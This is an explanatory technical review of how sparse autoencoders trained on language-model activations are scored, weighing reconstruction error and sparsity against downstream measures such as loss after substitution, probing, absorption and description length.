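# Judging sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error or by downstream usefulness

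## What sparse autoencoders do and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to make that activity easier to read. It converts the numbers the model computes at an intermediate step into a short list of active units, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions, and then uses the list to approximate the original numbers. SAEs are trained to make this approximation close, but people want them in order to learn what a model represents, monitor it, or change its behaviour. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million units on OpenAI's GPT-4 and said explicitly that reconstruction and sparsity were not what they ultimately cared about. Researchers have not settled on how to score SAEs instead.

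### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a long list of numbers for each token, revises that list layer by layer, and uses the final version to predict the next token. An activation is such a list at one point in the network, and researchers treat it as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream.

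*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck between earlier and later layers. A single attention or MLP component usually contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so a large error in reconstructing that component's output may do little harm, while a large error in reconstructing the stream itself damages everything computed after it.

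Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is Korean") than it has dimensions, so each feature is a direction across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, but warned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

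*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are each represented by an arrow of length one, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. When only red is present, the reading is 1 along the red arrow and −0.5 along the other two, so setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. When red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are present the arrows cancel. The scheme therefore works if the colours seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, generalises this to any case with more features than dimensions. Some directions must then overlap, but the interference stays tolerable when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

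SAEs are meant to find those directions from the activations alone. They rely on the assumption that each feature is a single direction, which is not always true. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent work on features with a more complicated geometry.

### The equations

Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ numbers. The SAE has an encoder, which produces a code $f(x)$ with $M$ numbers ($M$ much larger than $n$), and a decoder, which produces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

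$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries of the code to zero. Each entry is a latent, and a latent fires on a token when it is above zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of latent $i$, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the model is thought to have, since the two may not match.

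If a latent fires on a prompt asking for bomb-making instructions and on similar prompts, a researcher might label it "harmful request". That label is a guess, because training doesn't assign labels to latents.

The original training loss, which Bricken and colleagues used, adds a penalty to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The second term, the L1 norm, is the sum of the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without this term, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. Ideally, the term would penalise the number of active latents, but that count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

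The L1 penalty has a cost, shrinkage, which a case with one latent makes plain. Let the activation be $a$ times a direction of length one, with the decoder fixed. Training then minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best value is $f = a - \lambda/2$, always short of the true $a$. The "harmful request" latent would read too low every time it fired. Most later designs try to separate the choice of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly:

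- The ReLU SAE is the original: the encoder sets negative values to zero and the L1 penalty pushes more of them there.
- The Gated SAE, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, uses one path to decide which latents fire and another to estimate their values, and penalises only the deciding path.
- The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.
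- The BatchTopK SAE, by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest values across a whole batch, $k$ per token on average, so that some tokens get more latents than others.
- The JumpReLU SAE, by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes whatever lies below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly, with an estimated gradient to get round the jumps.

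### Reconstruction error, L0 and the trade-off curve

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ over many tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which according to Lieberum and colleagues can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Researchers therefore often divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation, and report the fraction of variance unexplained:

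$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

When the fraction of variance unexplained is 0, the reconstruction is perfect, and when it is 1, the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time. Some papers report explained variance, which is one minus this fraction. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per token. With an L0 of 50, the "harmful request" latent would typically be active alongside about 49 others.

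There is a tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity. At a fixed dictionary size, an SAE that may use more latents per token can reconstruct its input more accurately. Researchers train a series of SAEs at different sparsity levels and plot fidelity against L0. They measure fidelity by either the FVU or the model's next-token loss when it runs on the reconstruction. A new design counts as an improvement if its curve is better at every level of sparsity. *Jumping Ahead* used this comparison for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At any given L0, JumpReLU beat Gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK.

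A better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity does not necessarily make latents more interpretable. In the Gated SAE paper, the new design needed about half as many active latents as the ReLU SAE for comparable fidelity. Twelve people also rated 342 latents as interpretable, not interpretable or maybe, mostly without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher, and a significance test did not rule out that the designs were equally interpretable ($p = 0.06$). The sample was small and the raters were the authors and their colleagues, but the ratings showed nothing close to a twofold improvement.

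In *SAEBench*, a suite of evaluations for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the curve necessary but not sufficient. Papers on new designs still report it, including *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which adds tests of its own.

### No list of true features

All this matters more because nobody has a list of the features that a language model represents. Researchers can check an image classifier's predictions against the correct labels, but they can't count how many of a language model's features an SAE has found.

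Bricken and colleagues first looked for a single number they could use the way test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and its data, but this did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with hundreds of active latents per token and a low reconstruction error could score better than much sparser ones. They instead combined several checks, which were reading latents by hand, measuring how often they fired, watching the reconstruction loss, and testing the method on toy models with known features. Artificial data sets such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) still use the last approach, since they come with a list of the true features, which a real model lacks.

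In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues doubt that current SAEs come close to finding a set of true concepts, and say it is unclear whether such a set exists. Their SAEs did poorly in work on harmful requests, and they could not say why. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the SAE was right not to find one, or it may have one that the SAE missed.

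Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which they can measure in place of the quantity they care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) warns that researchers use these proxies to justify each small design change, and later work builds on the design that scores best. If the proxies rank SAEs badly, effort goes into changes that only look like progress.

### Three meanings of "downstream"

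Most critics of reconstruction error want SAEs judged "downstream", but the word has at least three meanings in this literature, and an SAE can do well by one and badly by another. Gao and colleagues use "downstream loss" for the language model's own prediction loss when it runs on the SAE's output. Karvonen and colleagues use "downstream" for interpretability tasks, many of which test how well latents match human-labelled concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, call for downstream tasks with strong baselines, meaning tasks people could also do without an SAE.

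**Loss after substitution.** The researcher replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at the SAE's layer as the model runs, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. The test needs no labels, and the "harmful request" latent affects the result only through its contribution to the reconstruction. If the SAE lacked that latent and the model needed the information to decide whether to refuse, the loss should rise on the opening words of the model's replies to harmful prompts. Those words are rare in ordinary text, so the average loss would presumably barely change.

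Even so, this loss can rank autoencoders differently from reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried, but it harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level.

**Concept metrics** start from a concept and measure how well latents isolate it. To test a latent labelled "harmful request", an evaluator collects prompts, labels each as harmful or harmless, and checks whether the latent's value separates the two groups. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $w \cdot x + b$, with weights learned from labelled examples. An ordinary probe reads the whole activation. In sparse probing, the classifier reads only $k$ latents, so with $k = 1$ it reads only the latent labelled "harmful request".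 A common score for both kinds of probe is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Feature absorption can lower a latent's score because a more specific latent, such as one for weapons, activates in its place on some harmful prompts.

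A latent may track a concept that the model doesn't use, so evaluators also intervene. Ablation sets a latent to zero, or to its average, and records what changes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction $d_i$ to the activation or holds the latent at a chosen value. Bricken and colleagues did both with a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers 1 to 10, to check that the output changed as the label implied. For a "harmful request" latent, ablation should remove the information that a probe for harmfulness relies on without affecting a probe for the prompt's language. Steering upward might make the model refuse harmless requests, such as one for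 a soup recipe.

**Practical tasks.** Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a task defined without reference to interpretability, which was to detect prompts with harmful intent. These included types of jailbreak that were not in the detector's training data. Jailbreaks are wordings that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The researchers also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. An SAE is useful here if it beats, or at least comes close to, the method a practitioner would use without it. That baseline was a linear probe on the full activation, and it was nearly perfect. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training prompts.

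Such a result is less clear as evidence about the latent. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that even an SAE with a complete and readable decomposition might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He took the failure as evidence more about the limits of interpretability on this kind of task than about SAEs in particular.

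## What reconstruction error leaves undetermined

Reconstruction error avoids this kind of dispute. It depends only on the activations and the SAE, so nobody has to choose a task, label prompts or tune a baseline. It also supplies a gradient at every training step. Human ratings of interpretability are often slow to collect and, as Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression*, supply no gradient. Because reconstruction error is averaged over very many tokens, it changes little from one measurement to the next.

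The better argument for judging SAEs by reconstruction error is that if an SAE drops a direction, such as the one that carries harmful intent, labelling the remaining directions won't bring it back. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a version of this for linear probes. If the activations are bounded and the probe is penalized for large weights, a small enough reconstruction error guarantees that a probe refitted to the reconstructions will predict nearly the same thing as one fitted to the originals, whatever the label.

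Real SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly. The GPT-2 SAE that Ayonrinde and colleagues use as their example explains 93% of the variance, and SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B for one study of absorption, described below, explained between 74% and 89%. It therefore matters which part is missing and how the latents divide up the part that remains. Reconstruction error does not show either, even if training for low error at a given sparsity does produce interpretable latents, as Karvonen and colleagues accept.

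### A latent for every activation

Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly, because it would have a latent pointing at every possible activation. With an L0 of 1 and no error, it would have the best possible trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. But it would only be a lookup table, in which every prompt asking for a bomb would have its own latent and nothing in the code would show what those prompts have in common.

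Nobody trains such an SAE, and researchers usually compare designs at a fixed dictionary size, which keeps them away from the extreme. But fixing the size doesn't determine which size is right. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors between dictionaries of different sizes, since a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to charge for the whole code. Imagine sending the activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the message must name the latent, which takes $\log_2 M$ bits in a dictionary of $M$, and give its value, which takes $B$ bits. The description length per token is then at most about

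$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

One way to choose among SAEs whose error is within a set tolerance is to pick the one with the shortest description. A wider dictionary may reduce the number of active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits.

Their GPT-2 SAE has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. Identifying those latents and giving their values at 7 bits each takes 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Their lookup table has one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so identifying the latent takes about 1,999 bits and giving its value takes 7. The paper's formula adds these two terms, which gives about 2,006 bits, but the paper reports their product, 13,993.

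The lookup table still has the longer code, but by a much smaller margin than the paper reports, and it is exact, while the SAE loses 7% of the variance. The main reason to reject the table is the size of its decoder, which also has to be sent. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of the formula because it is sent only once, but a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence would be astronomically large.

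They also tried the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error. When the dictionary was narrow and many latents were active, the latents looked like small fragments of digits. When it was wide and few were active, they looked like whole digits copied from the data. The description was shortest between these extremes, where the latents resembled pen strokes shared by several digits. Most people would choose that decomposition, but squared error could not have identified it because all the SAEs had the same error.

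Results on MNIST may not carry over to language models, however, and the GPT-2 figures were calculated from an existing SAE, so they don't test whether the shortest code has the best latents. The method also requires a series of training runs that takes a lot of compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, add that it can't select L0 for a dictionary of a given width, because it compares only SAEs that reconstruct about equally well. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accepts description length as a principled way to choose width, but leaves open whether the resulting latents pick out features that affect the model's behaviour. This seems the more basic difficulty, because a short code describes only the activations, and the model may use very little of what it describes.

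### Equal error, different readouts

Two SAEs can also have the same error and the same sparsity, yet differ in what a probe can read from their reconstructions. Deshpande proves this with an example of only two activations, each with two numbers.

Suppose that the activation $(1, 0)$ comes from a harmful prompt in English and $(0, 1)$ from a harmless prompt in Korean. SAE A reconstructs them as $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, while SAE B reconstructs them as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. Both use one latent per activation and have a total squared error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

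Now fit a probe for "harmful", with a target of 1 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. Deshpande uses ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error of the predictions plus $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, a penalty on the weights. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and an activation of length $t$ along its own axis, the prediction for the harmful prompt works out as

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + 1}$$

On the original activations, $t = 1$ and the prediction is 0.5. On A's reconstructions, $t = 1.5$ and the prediction rises to about 0.69, while on B's it stays at 0.5. For a "Korean" probe, A leaves the prediction unchanged and B shifts it. For each autoencoder, the squared difference from the original prediction is 0.037 on one probe and 0 on the other, so even the average over the two probes is the same for A and B. Someone who cares about harmful prompts should prefer B, but could not tell this from reconstruction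 error or L0.

The damage in this example is mild. A's overshoot moved the prediction closer to the correct answer of 1, and every probe here would be perfect without the penalty on the weights. A case where information is lost is easy to construct. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the other is +1 for Korean prompts and −1 for all others. An SAE that keeps only one coordinate has a squared error of 1 per token, whichever one it drops, and the dropped label can no longer be read from the reconstruction.

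Dropping a direction increases squared error by the direction's variance, which doesn't track its importance, so losing a faint direction adds little error even if the model depends on it. In Deshpande's measure of readout fidelity, the penalty for dropping a direction levels off once a probe can read the direction well, so a very large direction counts for little more than a moderately large one.

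Deshpande addresses this by adding a term to the training loss. The method fits ridge probes to the original activations, refits them to the reconstructions, and penalises disagreement between their predictions. The probes' targets are random, so the method needs no labels. The loss must still include the reconstruction term, because rotating all the reconstructions would leave the refitted probes' predictions unchanged but give the rest of the model activations in the wrong coordinates.

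On one layer of GPT-2 small, Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents, where the SAEs in each pair differed only in whether they were trained with the new term. The term reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6% to 11.4% on held-out activations, and reconstruction error also fell slightly in all three pairs. The SAEs trained with the term did clearly better on 67% to 69% of random targets and clearly worse on 9% to 10%. In a separate experiment on artificial data, Deshpande specified in advance which family of readouts to protect, and disagreement on that family fell by 25.3%.

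The new term did not improve everything people want from an SAE. When Deshpande ran GPT-2 on the reconstructions, its accuracy at completing a sentence with the right one of two names was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs than with the old. In a single pair of SAEs for another small model, Pythia-160M, probes restricted to five latents scored only 0.004 lower in AUC with the new term. The changed objective preserved more of what a probe can read from the whole reconstruction, without concentrating concepts in fewer latents. These results come from a few training runs on small models, but they show that training can change what can be read from a reconstruction while barely changing the reconstruction error.

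### Feature absorption

A latent can also fail to track the feature it appears to represent, even when the reconstruction is perfect and the dictionary is an ordinary size. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traces one such failure to hierarchical features. Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $p$ is the direction of a parent feature, such as "harmful request", and $c$ is the direction of a child feature that occurs only with it, such as "asks about weapons". The activation is $x = p + c$ for harmful requests about weapons and $x = p$ for other harmful requests.

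The readable solution has one latent pointing along $p$ and another along $c$, and both fire on a request about weapons. If the second latent points along $p + c$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself and the first can stay inactive, so the child's latent has absorbed the parent feature. The error is zero in both solutions, but the second needs only one active latent instead of two.

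Chanin and colleagues also show that gradient descent has a continuous path to this solution. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On a request about weapons, the "harmful request" latent takes the value $1 - \delta$, and the weapons latent takes the value 1 and points along $c + \delta p$. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The sum of the two values is $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, and nothing in the error pushes back.

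This proof allows the absorbing direction to be longer than one, which many SAEs forbid. With the length fixed at one, the weapons latent would have to take the value $\sqrt{2}$, so full absorption would reduce the sum from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. TopK SAEs have no penalty on this sum, but absorption frees a place among the active latents that can be used to reduce error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE they trained on artificial data with a hierarchy. A weaker form also appeared in an SAE with the L1 penalty when the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

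"A is for Absorption" looks for absorption in a real model by using a parent feature whose correct value can always be checked, the first letter of a word. The paper prompts Gemma 2 2B with examples of words and their first letters, then examines the activation on the word in question. In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires), was 0.81. Yet it did not fire on the word "short", which the model can spell.

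Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" and its variants. Its component along the direction of a linear probe for S was only about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect nearly vanished when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it. So the information that "short" starts with S had moved into the latent for the word itself.

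They turned this case into a metric, the absorption rate, which they calculate for each letter as follows:

1. Find the latent or latents that act as a classifier for the letter, using sparse probing.
2. Collect the words on which all of these are silent but an ordinary linear probe gives the right answer.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the wrong ones.
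4. Count the word as absorbed if the most influential latent leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the linear probe classifies correctly.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds from *Gemma Scope* and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, so making the dictionary larger, which lowers reconstruction error, made absorption worse.

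The metric probably undercounts absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token and ablating at the original token has no effect. Karvonen and colleagues use an adapted version that covers all layers and counts partial absorption. More seriously, both versions test only spelling. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so the hierarchy is perfect, but a feature like "harmful request" may not be related so neatly to its special cases. If it is, a monitor that uses only the general latent will miss whole categories of harmful prompts, and inspecting the latent's strongest examples will not reveal the gap.

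### Feature splitting

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. In one *Gemma Scope* SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". They don't consider such splitting a problem in itself, because the two latents together still cover the letter and someone inspecting the SAE can find both. To detect splitting, they add latents to a sparse probe one at a time and count a latent as part of a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The second "L" latent raised it by about 0.08, while later ones added less than 0.01 each.

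Some splits are wasteful, such as the dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts that Bricken and colleagues reported. Ayonrinde and colleagues show why a sparsity measure favors them. If two features, $a$ and $b$, sometimes occur together, an SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together, for "$a$ only", "$b$ only" and "both". The reconstruction is the same, but the three-latent version always has a lower L0 because it uses one latent instead of two when both features occur.

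Description length is a more sensible criterion here. Suppose each of the two features occurs on 10% of tokens, independently of the other. Splitting lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19, but it raises the number of bits per token needed to specify which latents are active from 0.938 to 0.954. If each feature still occurs on 10% of tokens but the two occur together on 8%, splitting reduces that number from 0.938 to 0.685, and it is reasonable to treat "both" as a concept of its own.

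Minimizing description length doesn't prevent absorption if each latent is coded separately. Absorption makes the parent latent fire less often, which reduces the bits needed to transmit it if it was already active on fewer than half the tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code that transmits the child only when the parent is active. This code is always shorter than coding "bird" and "animal other than a bird" as separate latents, but it requires a different kind of SAE.

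### The wrong number of active latents

Correlation between features can make latents mix them, even without a hierarchy, if the SAE has too few active latents per token. Papers on new designs usually present this number, L0, as a free choice, with each value giving a different but legitimate trade-off. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE set below it learns the wrong directions.

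They began with artificial activations built from five features, two of them active on average, where one feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each took on part of the direction of the feature that tended to occur with them. This happens because, when the SAE has no room to activate a feature's own latent, adding some of that feature's direction to the latents that usually accompany it recovers part of what would be missing.

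Negative correlations cause a similar problem. When the common feature tended not to occur with the others, the latents for those other features included a negative component of the common feature's direction. Most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together, so the authors suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

The strongest evidence against reconstruction error comes from a larger artificial model with 50 features, of which an average of 11 are active. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE given the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Anyone choosing between them by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not a local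 minimum of the error, so starting training from a better point would not help.

With L0 set correctly, at 11, training the SAE to minimise reconstruction error recovered every feature in this setting. Setting L0 too high was less harmful than setting it too low. Many latents were still correct at 18, but all of them were affected at 5.

With a real language model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions, because latents that mix in the same features should point in more similar directions. On artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. It also had a clear minimum on Llama 3.2 1B, but on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. For both models,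 sparse probing on more than 100 tasks worked best at an L0 of about 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

The figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with the spelling experiments, where single latents in Gemma 2 2B classified first letters best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The best L0 also differed from letter to letter. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. The SAEs had different designs, and a test of one latent needs features to be more cleanly separated into latents than a probe that can combine several, up to 16 in one of the later experiments. But the disagreement may also be real. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others, and they suspect that this can happen at a given L0. If so, a language model has no single correct L0 at which reconstruction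 error would become a reliable guide.

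## Next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation

Loss after substitution measures what an SAE's error does to the model's predictions, instead of how large the error is. Researchers run the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and usually compare the two sets of predictions in two ways. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the token that actually came next, and they report how much it rises. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. If $p$ is the original distribution over the vocabulary and $q$ is the distribution after substitution, then

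$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose the original model gives probability 0.5 to the correct token and 0.5 to one alternative. After substitution, the correct token still has 0.5, but the alternative has 0.05 and an unrelated token has 0.45. The cross-entropy loss has not changed, so by that measure the reconstruction is perfect, but the KL divergence is about 1.15.

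### Loss recovered

A rise in loss is hard to judge on its own. Many papers therefore compare it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{sub}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

If a model's loss is 2.0 with the original activation, 12.0 when the activation is zeroed, and 2.2 when the reconstruction replaces it, the loss recovered is $(12.0 - 2.2)/(12.0 - 2.0)$, or 98%.

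This score is high mainly because the reference point is the zeroed model, which does worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, a strategy with a loss of about 10.8. An SAE that raised the loss three times as much, to 2.6, would still score 94%.

The reference point also depends on where the SAE is applied, since zeroing one MLP usually raises the loss much less than zeroing the residual stream. If zeroing an MLP raised the loss only to 2.5, an SAE there with the same substituted loss of 2.2 would score 60%. That looks poor next to the other SAE's nearly perfect score, even though both harm the model's predictions equally.

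Gao and colleagues raised this objection about their own results in 2024. They replaced GPT-4's activations five-sixths of the way through the network with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, and reported in a footnote that this recovered 98.2% of the loss. In the main text, they reported that training a language model to the same loss would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

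An SAE can recover most of the loss and still leave a model equivalent to one trained with much less compute, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 would correspond to dividing compute by $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. The hypothetical SAE that recovered 98% of the loss would then leave a model equivalent to one trained with about 15% of the original compute.

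The compute-equivalent measure is easier to interpret, but it requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, which few researchers outside the large laboratories have. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. GPT-4 running on reconstructions might keep skills that a model trained with a tenth of the compute lacks, and lose others that such a model has.

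### Whether squared error predicts the loss

Gao and colleagues also checked how well squared error predicts the harm to the model. When they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, the harm followed a clean power law in squared error, whether they measured it by KL divergence or by the rise in cross-entropy. Cutting squared error by a given factor therefore always cut the harm by a corresponding factor. Among SAEs that differ only in width, then, the substitution test adds little information beyond squared error.

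The relationship was less dependable outside such a series. On GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128 and the same squared error, TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did. The power law also failed to hold when Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with one value of $k$ and ran it with another. Raising $k$ well above its training value increased squared error substantially but affected the model's loss less.

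Explained variance can also mislead in comparisons between language models, because it can improve simply when the activations vary more. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that at fixed sparsity, explained variance improved with scale while the SAEs preserved the model's behaviour less well. The log covers one common setting, the middle layers of the residual stream, and doesn't claim a general scaling law.

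### Errors of the same size

The harm an error does depends on its direction as well as its size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee therefore called the SAE errors pathological.

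In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) traced much of this gap to how Gurnee chose the random points. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between the two as the direction of the error.

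An earlier study by Heimersheim and Mendel moved each activation towards another random activation. This partly subtracts the original activation, which does extra damage and makes the comparison unfair. With the corrected baseline, random errors generally did about as much harm as SAE errors of the same length. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain the variation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, put the correction more strongly, writing that the effect disappears.

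The correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but squared error is still a poor measure of fidelity. Random errors that follow the shape of real activations did more harm than random errors with the same squared error spread over all directions. And if an SAE is supposed to keep what the model uses, errors no more harmful than realistic noise are a modest achievement.

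*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) points to another difference between real activations and those assembled from SAE latents. Real activations sit on plateaus, meaning that a small change to one barely affects GPT-2's output. The assembled activations lacked these plateaus, even when they were built to match some statistical and geometric properties of real ones.

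To study what SAE reconstructions leave out, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to their reconstruction errors, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The predictable part of the error could include features that the SAE has not learned but a wider one might.

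The unpredictable part of the error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, seems harder to remove. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. Searching for a better set of active latents each time the SAE ran, instead of relying on its encoder, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues also trained one new SAE on the nonlinear part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE and another on the linear part. The first left 59% of the variance unexplained and the second left 54%. The first SAE's latents also scored lower on an automated test of interpretability.

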